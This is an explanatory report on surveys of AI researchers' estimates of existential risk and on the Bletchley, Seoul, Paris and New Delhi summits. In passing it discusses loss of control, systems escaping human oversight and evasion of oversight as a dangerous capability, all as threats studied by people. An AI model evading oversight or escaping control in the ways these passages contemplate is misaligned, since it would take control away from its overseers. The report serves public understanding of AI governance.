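When few people answer a survey, its result can be far too high or too low. Suppose 15% of the researchers invited respond, and half of them put the risk at 10% or more. That half is 7.5% of everyone invited. The true share of invited researchers who hold this view could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the other 85% hold it, to 92.5%, if all of them do. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the people who didn't respond. If they were half as likely as respondents to say 10% or more, for example, the true share would be about 29%.

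The median is more sensitive to who responded. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for all the researchers invited would be below 5%.

AI Impacts tried to limit this problem. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to make it harder for people to accept or decline based on their views on extinction. In a trial, people offered $50 replied at a substantially higher rate than people offered nothing, so the team offered the money to everyone. It also sent at least four reminders.

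Few people left once they saw the questions. Grace and colleagues report that 3,270 people opened the 2023 survey and 492 of them left without answering anything. If all 492 would have put the risk below 10%, the share giving 10% or more on the general question would fall only from 47% to 40%. Of those who did answer something, 95% reached the end. (In 2022 only 73% did, so this defence is weaker for that round.)

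The team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited. These gaps probably had little effect on the median. Women made up only about a tenth of each group, and AI Impacts says the median was at least 5% among both industry and academic respondents.

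Enthusiasts for AI safety may well have been keener to reply to the AI Impacts survey, but they did not produce its 5% median for extinction or severe disempowerment. The most persuasive check compares respondents by how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% said "a great deal", and those who said "a little" or "very little" gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

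Bias in the other direction is still possible. A researcher who finds speculation about AI's future pointless may delete even a vaguely worded invitation, and would probably have given a low number. In 2024 AI Impacts included a link for people to explain why they were declining. Only 12 used it, and two of them declined partly because they opposed what such research might lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down. AI Impacts also points out that its response rate is normal for a survey of this size, but that only means other surveys have the same problem.

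Concern about extinction could be a fringe view in the field only if non-respondents differed enormously from respondents. But a moderate difference is quite possible and could easily halve a median. AI Impacts suggests a better test would be to offer some people much more than $50 and see whether their answers differ.

### Leading questions and the sponsor's interest

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI and a member of its sceptical 2009 panel, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some required respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it. He complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying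 how it would happen.

Dietterich is right that the broad question assumes HLMI, but the assumption is unlikely to have inflated the results, because the mean answer in 2023 was lower than for the three extinction questions, which don't assume it. Van Erven's complaint is also fair, but describing a mechanism might have made the results more alarming, as mentioning loss of control did. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before seeing any mention of extinction.

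A different kind of framing could change the answers far more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answers as "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way.

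If AI researchers reacted like that, the 5% would mean almost nothing. AI Impacts replies that someone whose real guess is one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that researchers who have thought more about the subject give slightly higher answers than the rest. Both arguments are reasonable, but the lightning format still needs to be tried on AI researchers. Giving it to half of the next sample would be easy and would show whether they react the same way.

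Critics also point to the survey's funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 survey, and AI Impacts has received support from Effective Altruism Funds. All three have backed work on existential risk. Grace answers that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents. She writes that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce that bias.

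Readers can check her claim themselves. The team registered its plans for the survey and the analysis in advance, and published the questions and the anonymised answers, so a critic can redo the calculations. A sponsor is more likely to influence which surveys get done. A foundation that worried mainly about unemployment would presumably have paid for a long survey about jobs.

The choice of venues matters in a similar way. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts does not invite authors from the leading AI ethics conferences. Those authors might well have been less worried about extinction and more worried about discrimination. The results therefore describe people who publish at mainstream technical venues, a narrower group than the "AI experts" in many headlines.

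### What worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) argue that AI Impacts treats its respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how varied their concerns are. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 replies. One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", let respondents raise any topic in their own words.

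The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, wrote an article titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered the question with "Our survey suggests not".

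That conclusion goes too far, because a person's greatest worry doesn't show how likely they think other outcomes are. Imagine 100 researchers who all see a 5% chance of extinction and are all certain there will be a flood of AI misinformation. All of them could name misinformation as their main worry, in which case the median probability of extinction would be 5% even though none of them had named extinction. AI Impacts' own respondents show a milder version of this pattern, since they also ranked misinformation first.

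Still, the two results are somewhat hard to reconcile. A 5% chance that eight billion people die amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and few people would say that misinformation is worse than that. Perhaps researchers don't worry in proportion to probability and harm, or think the danger is too distant to trouble them now. But some of them may not hold the 5% very firmly. They could have come up with the number just to answer a survey question, without believing it enough to act on it. The UCL result makes that more plausible.

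The 3.4% also leaves out related fears. Another 4.0% of answers were about keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control, 2.0% about superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6% about unspecified safety problems and 1.0% about human disempowerment. Because one answer could count in several categories, all five together, including the 3.4%, cover at most 12% of answers.

The objection that the AI Impacts surveys had a low response rate also applies to this one. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The replies they analysed came from 4.3% of the people invited. They did not pay participants, and they acknowledge that people interested in such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative of the field.

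The Cybernews poll made headlines but is a much weaker survey. It polled 103 researchers online over nine days in October 2026, a few weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Playtech led with the almost 40% who wanted slower development. Another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, so the headline could have been that a majority wanted development slowed or paused. The 9.7% who expected AI to have an extremely negative long-term effect on humanity were only ten people. Playtech warns only in its final paragraph that the poll is not a consensus of the field.

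The poll also shows how much a question's format can affect the answers. When Cybernews asked about the greatest risk of the next ten years, 20.4% chose AI systems pursuing goals their designers did not intend, and 37.9% chose misuse by people. In the UCL survey, only 4.0% of answers mentioned alignment or control. Events in the two years between the surveys may explain part of the difference, but people are also more likely to choose a worry from a short list than to think of it unprompted.

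### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that AI researchers and professional forecasters have no special knowledge that would make their guesses about extinction better than anyone else's. If so, even a survey that asked a neutral question and got a reply from every researcher would only collect guesses.

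They first consider how people justify probabilities in other fields. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. Comparisons with extinct animals or the industrial revolution are little help in judging whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike without having seen one, because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts using well-understood physics. There is no comparable theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which others might reasonably trust if the forecaster had a good enough record.

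Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a forecaster's track record doesn't help us judge their estimates of very rare events. One forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does too, except that they never go below 1%, so they report a one-in-a-million risk as 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. Such events almost never happen, so the mistake hardly affects the second forecaster's score. Showing with 95% confidence that the first forecaster is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

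Forecasters could therefore exaggerate tiny risks without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect they do, partly because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it, and partly because giving a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the AI safety community. They conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply combine researchers' guesses, and should choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

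The point about track records is convincing, but it undermines low estimates as well. Nobody can verify either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the AI experts' 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor still say that governments should prefer the superforecasters' numbers if they use any of them, although by their own argument, skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to extinction risk. They also suspect that forecasters lean towards high estimates, which fits badly with the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave the lowest median of the four groups.

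Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want to restrict AI should have to justify their numbers. One commenter on their essay replied that uncertainty means the forecasts could be too low as well as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a prediction about something that has never happened.

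AI Impacts responds that there is no alternative to guessing. Whether a government restricts AI development or lets it continue, its decision depends on a guess about how large the risk is, even if nobody writes down a number. AI Impacts doesn't claim that its respondents' forecasts are reliable, but it argues that the surveys disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried, and that this is reason enough to investigate further.

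How precise a probability needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose a safety programme would cost $10 billion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the risk is 5%, the programme would save 40 million lives on average, at $250 each. If the risk is 0.38%, the cost would be about $3,300 per life, which is still very cheap. The programme would begin to look doubtful only if the risk were around one in a million, when the cost would reach $12.5 million per life. A government could therefore approve it without deciding whether AI experts or superforecasters are right.

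Halting AI development is a harder case because it could cost trillions of dollars and delay medical advances, so whether it is justified might well depend on which estimate is correct. Narayanan and Kapoor would also object that the calculation lets a very large number of deaths justify almost anything, and that "a tenth" is as much a guess as the risk itself. Both objections are fair, and they make rough probabilities a weak basis for drastic precautions, though still useful for choosing cheap ones.

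Another comment on the essay is that the risk depends on what people do about it. AI Impacts does not tell respondents how much effort to assume, so one researcher may answer 2% because they expect governments to act, while another who sees the same danger answers 20% because they expect nothing to be done. Surveys could partly fix this by specifying a scenario. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* specified business as usual for its panel of 272 experts, which makes their answers easier to compare. Some ambiguity remains, because companies already try to make their products controllable as a normal part of business.

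Lohn (2026) takes a position between these two sides in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, the CSET brief that uses the example of the partly hidden die. Lohn proposes that experts split 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. One expert who says 25% might mean 25% certainty of catastrophe, 75% certainty of safety and no ignorance. Another might mean 0.1% certainty of catastrophe, 0.3% certainty of safety and 99.6% ignorance. Both experts' evidence favours safety by three to one, but the second admits to knowing almost nothing. A survey that collects only a probability records 25% for both. Asking for the split would not produce new evidence, and experts would still be making up their numbers, but policymakers could see how much of an estimate rests on evidence.

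### Why 241 language models agree

In November 2026, Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 AI models from 33 developers, repeating each query five times (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The same range for AI researchers who answered the question in 2023 was 0% to 70%. Loss of control was the cause named in 88% of the models' answers.

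Agreement among many sources is strong evidence only if they reached their conclusions separately. Otherwise, they may all be repeating the same mistake. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, which include articles about p(doom) and probably the published survey results. Developers then train them further in similar ways, often to give moderate answers on disputed subjects. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of the explanations. Kauk says the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and may suggest a consensus that does not exist among people.

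The models' 10% figure probably did not come from AI Impacts' latest median, which is also 10%. Half of the models came out before 5 March 2026, and AI Impacts did not publish that result until September, so those models cannot have copied it. They could have learned from the 10% median for loss of control in the earlier surveys, or from the many people who have given similar figures in public.

Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as simple copying. Models that cost more to use, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, with the typical estimate rising from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Models that reasoned for longer gave about the same best guess but a higher upper limit. Kauk raises the possibility that advanced models are starting to draw on some knowledge of their own abilities, though the study does not show this. More capable models may also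 have absorbed more of the writing on AI risk, much of it by people who are worried. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates stay the same in models trained without the published figures.

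## How did catastrophic AI risk reach governments at Bletchley Park and Seoul?

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union declared that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed. At a second summit in Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within limits that each company would set for itself. Neither the declaration nor the companies' promise is legally binding.

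### How Britain came to host a summit

Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI shortly before he became prime minister in October 2022. Matt Clifford, an investor with contacts in Silicon Valley, arranged the meeting. According to a profile of Clifford on Magzter, Sunak was impressed by an early demonstration of the technology but did not immediately understand what it would mean, and ChatGPT's success surprised him.

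On 24 May 2023 Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists the risks they discussed, from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". The three executives also agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with £100 million in initial funding.

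TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account of the meeting, based on interviews with two people who knew about it. After a polite conversation about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the dangers. He invited them to a summit Britain was planning for November and persuaded each to let the taskforce test new models before release. TIME also reports that he asked why they had signed a statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety did not publish that statement until the following week, so either the executives had signed it in advance or TIME's sources conflated two conversations.

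Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, the day he met President Biden in Washington. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* refers to the experts who had warned "last week" that AI could endanger humanity. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at the time as panicked and only beginning to work out how to respond to chatbots. The extinction statement gave Sunak a good public reason for a summit, but it probably did not give him the idea, if TIME is right that he was already inviting people on 24 May.

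Sunak appointed Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, as his representatives for the summit. In September they began talks with other countries and the leading AI companies. Henry de Zoete, the prime minister's adviser on AI, led the overall effort, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

### A narrow agenda and a short guest list

The organisers limited the Bletchley Park summit to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities. In the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they chose to focus on misuse, such as an attacker using AI to help with a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems. They left out bias, misinformation and mass automation, saying that other international bodies and national governments were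 already dealing with them.

They also planned for only about 100 guests. Clifford explained in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) that Bletchley Park was small and that he wanted a focused discussion. Places would be split roughly equally between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. Everyone else could contribute through social media or four events held beforehand with bodies such as the Royal Society. About 150 people eventually came. The official guest list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 27 foreign governments and 46 universities, charities and research groups, alongside companies and international organisations.

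China was the most contentious guest. In June the government had emphasised "likeminded allies" and an "open, democratic international system", which made an invitation to China seem unlikely. But the same announcement ranked Britain third in AI, behind the United States and China, so a summit on frontier AI would have had an obvious gap without China. The final list included the Chinese government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent. Gill wrote in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, that Sunak seems to have weathered the controversy. Elon Musk, who also attended, called China's involvement "essential".

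A week before the summit, Sunak spoke at the Royal Society in London, where he did not need other governments to agree with what he said. *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans*, a post on LessWrong, quotes him warning that humanity "could lose control of AI completely". He called this an extreme and very unlikely case, and said people did not need to be "losing sleep" over it yet.

### What the declaration commits its signatories to

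*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) begins with the benefits of AI, then turns to harms in daily life. The signatories list fairness, bias, privacy, human rights and deceptive content among the matters that need attention, and call all of them "critically important". The declaration first mentions frontier AI in its fourth paragraph.

The Bletchley Declaration names two sources of danger, "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Its signatories are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. The next sentence, which made the headlines, begins "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

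Each part of that wording makes it easier for governments to sign. "Potential" gives no indication of how likely the harm is. The signatories don't define "catastrophic", which some researchers use for a million deaths and others for 800 million. "Issues of control" is milder than "loss of control", the phrase in the organisers' agenda. The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear, and a government that feared nothing worse than a crippling cyberattack could accept all of the wording.

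The declaration is just as cautious about obligations. The signatories resolve to cooperate on frontier risks to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". They say that companies building unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only "encourage" them to be open about their plans. They also say that countries should consider "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation and may each take a different approach. Their most definite commitments are to support an international network of safety research and to meet again in 2024. The declaration sets no limits on what companies may build and imposes no penalties.

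The text was not very strong, but a wide range of countries signed it. Besides the United States, China and most large European countries, the signatories included India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Israel, Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda. New Zealand was invited but did not join until October 2024.

Some journalists overstated what the governments had agreed to. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) said the countries had accepted that AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity", although nothing in the declaration is about humanity as a whole. *On the UK Summit*, another LessWrong post, complained that the declaration had neglected existential risk, but still called the summit a success. Its account of the wording is more accurate than Silicon UK's. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on extreme risks, was more generous in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025).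 He thought Bletchley was unique in taking seriously, at least implicitly, the possibility that companies would succeed in building AGI.

### What the participants said

Participants were more direct in private. On the first day they split into eight closed roundtables, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) includes the chairs' notes. The notes name only the chairs, so they show which points came up but not who made them or how many people agreed.

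Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the discussion of loss of control. Participants concluded that existing models were fairly easy to control, because they needed human prompting and usually failed when asked to plan towards a goal over time. They saw no existential risk from these models and thought it unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to escape human oversight. But they had too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems. They suggested that governments might restrict or even pause some frontier development in the near term while safety research continued. A pause would depend on governments being able to stop "bad actors" from ignoring it.

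At another table, led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, participants used the word "existential" differently, to describe threats to institutions rather than to human survival. They called the societal effects of known frontier AI an existential threat to democracy, human rights and equality, and wanted governments to make better use of existing laws.

There was more agreement at other tables. Participants in the misuse discussion thought models like GPT-4 made it slightly easier for unskilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons, and that this would get worse. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired a table on unpredictable advances, where participants warned that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its developer has released it openly. Participants at a table chaired by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary,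 wanted better company safety policies within "months, not years", and said those policies could not replace government regulation.

That last point was awkward for the host, since Sunak considered it too early to legislate. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on outcomes of UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), the lecturer Ana Valdivia noted that his position contrasted with the roundtables' conclusions. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists several tougher ideas that participants put off to later meetings. These included presuming that models are dangerous until their developers prove them safe, and letting governments test models early in training, before anyone knows what they can do. Participants also disagreed about which risks should come first and about openly released models, which some valued for transparency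 and innovation.

The heads of the companies mostly supported the government. When Sunak announced the summit, Hassabis called international cooperation essential, and Amodei said an "enormous amount of work" remained to make AI safe. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, published their safety policies just before the meeting. Afterwards, Sunak interviewed Musk in public. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* calls this a "silly decision" but defends the summit as a very good idea that was well executed.

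### Testing agreements and safety institutes

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately) discussed how to test new models. The group did not include China, India or most of the other countries that had signed the declaration the day before.

In the British chair's summary of the whole summit, countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement from the session, is weaker. In it, governments "plan" to invest in testing, "depending on their circumstances", and recognise their growing role in making sure outside evaluations take place. They would share results with other countries where it was safe. The statement doesn't specify how much access a company must give or what happens if a model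 does badly, and no company promised to delay a release at a government's request.

To do this work, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which he called the first of its kind in the world. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, then announced an American institute at the summit. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety to UK* (2023) interpreted her announcement as a sign that Washington did not want to give up leadership to its ally. Rivalry may have helped by producing two institutes instead of one.

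The British institute gained access to unreleased models. *Jade Leung*, Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile of the institute's technology chief, reported that it had completed two pre-release tests, one of them on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes the institute as respected in both Washington and Brussels, but points out that it cannot make a company or a government act on its findings. By November 2024 there were ten such bodies in an international network, according to the AI Safety Institute's review of its first year. The institutes are probably the most useful product of Bletchley, because they employ people to examine models instead of relying on companies' claims about what the models can do, though they still need those companies' permission.

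The countries at the summit also backed a scientific report on frontier AI, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, to lead it.

### Whose interests the agenda served

Critics' main complaints about the Bletchley summit were that it gave large AI companies too much influence and that speculation about the future would crowd out existing harms. Before the summit, Gill's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* reported objections to its narrow range of participants and "doom-laden" focus. In RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, the technology commentator Stephanie Hare argued that the preliminary events were no substitute for including trade unions, civil liberties groups and children's organisations.

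The published guest list only partly addressed her point. It included the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, both known for work on discrimination and corporate power, but no trade union or children's charity. Companies were much better represented, with 40 industry organisations, half of them headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Alexandra van Huffelen, a Dutch minister at the summit, told Computer Weekly (*AI Safety Summit Day one*) that she would like more people to be present to represent themselves, including more from poorer countries.

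Some critics examined the organisers' connections. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the campaign group The Citizens, notes that Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two founders of DeepMind, had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First. Byline Times (2023) raised similar questions about Paul Christiano, a taskforce member who had worked at OpenAI until 2021. The government did not respond when asked whether he still had a financial interest in the company. Ministers should have disclosed such ties clearly. However, the ties do not show that anyone changed the agenda for money, and Christiano had been worried about AI for years.

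Peta Masters, a computer scientist quoted in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), feared that leading developers benefit from mystifying non-specialists and exaggerating. This is plausible, because talk of dangerous power can impress investors and gives ministers a reason to seek the companies' advice. The related claim that companies used the summit to obtain rules that would shut out smaller competitors fits the outcome less well, because Bletchley produced no licences or laws. The companies accepted some outside testing but remained free to build what they liked.

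The organisers replied that they had not meant to "minimise the wider societal risks", and had left them to other forums to avoid duplicating work. Sunak also said that governments should deal with immediate harms alongside frontier ones. The organisers' defence is reasonable for a two-day meeting, but it assumes that other forums get as much attention from prime ministers and company heads, which they seldom do.

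The Bletchley documents largely contradict the fear that present harms would be ignored. The declaration has a full paragraph on them, participants raised them on both days, and the second day's discussions included deepfakes and the many elections due in 2024. Jack Stilgoe, a University College London professor who had often criticised the focus on existential risk, wrote on social media that he was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of risks in the declaration, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*. That breadth disappointed people who had hoped for a clear warning about extinction.

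### Seoul and the promise to stop

Britain and South Korea held the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly online. Its main result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreed to by 16 companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* notes that companies from the Middle East and Asia also took part, among them Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. A Chinese company's signature was a small advance, because China's government had stayed out of the testing arrangement at Bletchley.

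Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and at what point it would consider them "intolerable". In the most extreme cases, if it could not keep a risk below that threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government. Suppose a company considers it intolerable for a model to give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon. If tests show that a new model can do this, the company has to add safeguards that reliably prevent it or, if none work, give up the model.

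This promise goes further than anything in the Bletchley Declaration because it specifies when a company must stop. Its weakness is that the company controls every step. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, explains that the company itself decides what level of risk is intolerable. Governments could offer advice "as appropriate". A company could keep the promise by choosing a threshold that its models were unlikely to reach, or by judging its own safeguards generously.

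In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations promised to agree on common thresholds for when a model's abilities would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards. These abilities might include helping someone make chemical or biological weapons and, as *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* adds, evading human oversight. China took part in the summit but did not join this agreement. Six months later the British institute was still working with others to "flesh out specific thresholds", so governments had no shared standard for checking the companies' frameworks.

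The companies were supposed to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. There is no agreed count of how many of the 16 met the deadline, partly because each company decided what its framework should contain. Counting every published policy gives a higher number than counting only those with clear thresholds and a commitment to stop. Several signatories had already published safety policies before Bletchley. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) reports that more organisations had joined the commitments by 7 February 2025, and that many of the original signatories later sent their first reports on managing AI risk to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. Signing up and filing reports show interest, but they do not show that a company would give up a valuable model.

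In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) judge both summits a success. They argue that regular meetings turned discussion into firm commitments and strengthened companies' safety teams. They are well placed to know, but they are not independent, since de Zoete was one of the main authors and Bengio also contributed. They also published in January 2025, before the deadline for the frameworks.

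The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still examines models before release, but the companies' promise to stop looks weaker than it did in 2024. In February 2026 Anthropic, one of the 16 companies, dropped a pledge in its own policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

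## Why did the Paris and New Delhi summits give catastrophic risk less room?

Catastrophic risk received less attention at the Paris and New Delhi summits mainly because each host chooses its own agenda, and France and India wanted to use theirs to attract investment and involve countries that Bletchley and Seoul had left out. Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025 made it harder to return the subject to the agenda, but France had already widened the agenda by then.

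### Paris, February 2025

France held the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Britain had called the first one the AI Safety Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron's government called this one the AI Action Summit. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, lists its five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was part of the trust track. The organisers invited about 90 countries, roughly three times as many as took part in Seoul, and added two days of science, a cultural weekend and dozens of side events.

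A few weeks before the Paris summit, Dennis and colleagues hoped it would include progress reports from the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. The organisers left these reports out of the programme, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. They also gave little prominence to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment Britain had commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead. About 100 experts had completed it in January with the backing of 30 countries, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) expected them to present it in Paris. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that they presented it at a side event while company executives took centre stage.

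The French organisers openly dismissed the subject. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for Macron, called existential risks "science fiction", and banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The organisers had also moved the scientists' report to a side event. JD Vance, the American vice-president, criticised excessive regulation of AI and reaffirmed his government's "hands-off" approach, according to Torchio (2025) in *The Paris Summit*.

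The AI Action Summit's final text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), praises the work done at Bletchley and Seoul and notes the "voluntary commitments launched there". The only specific risk it promises to keep addressing is the risk to "information integrity". When a draft leaked the week before, Stuart Russell called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who expected human-level AI "almost certainly no later than 2030", called the summit a "missed opportunity".

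### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Torchio reports that the American delegation objected to references to existential risk and environmental impact and to a role for the United Nations. In the published statement, the signatories do promise to make AI sustainable and to help start a UN dialogue on AI, but there is no reference to existential risk. Transformer reports that the leaked draft was identical to the final version, so either any such reference had been removed at least a week before the summit, or the Americans were objecting to something said in the talks.

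The British government gave almost the opposite reason, saying that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough about "harder questions around national security". The commentary published by RUSI suggests that Britain may have wanted to defend what it had started at Bletchley. But a year later Britain and the United States both signed the New Delhi declaration, which contains even less about governance and only one sentence on security. Reluctance to break with Washington would explain Britain's decisions at both summits better than a principled objection to weak wording, although this is only an inference from which countries signed each document.

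### New Delhi, February 2026

India held the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was by far the largest. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 recorded participants, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris. The two figures are not directly comparable, because New Delhi was the first summit in the series that people could attend without an invitation.

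The New Delhi summit's seven working groups, which the organisers called "chakras", covered skills, access to AI for social empowerment, trust, energy efficiency, science, wider access to AI resources, and economic growth. Brazil and Japan chaired the group on safe and trusted AI, which planned to produce a shared collection of testing tools and a global governance framework. Abhishek Singh, a lead organiser, insisted in an interview for Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* that the safety of frontier models would "remain on the table". He also said that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" and that, although risks remained, "over the last two years, the worst has not come true".

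Singh's last remark is accurate but doesn't contradict what people said at Bletchley. Participants there also saw no existential risk from the models of 2023, but worried about more capable systems that might follow. About two weeks before Singh's summit, Anthropic and OpenAI warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their newest models.

The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "catastrophic". Its closest reference to the subject is the statement that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The signatories recognise the collection of testing tools, now called the Trusted AI Commons, as "voluntary and non-binding". The declaration does not include the governance framework. Discussions at the summit had little chance of changing the text because officials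 had almost finished it beforehand. A draft of 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is nearly identical to the final version.

Counts of the countries endorsing the declaration vary because more joined after the summit. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations as the summit ended. Within days, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU. The ministry's list has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

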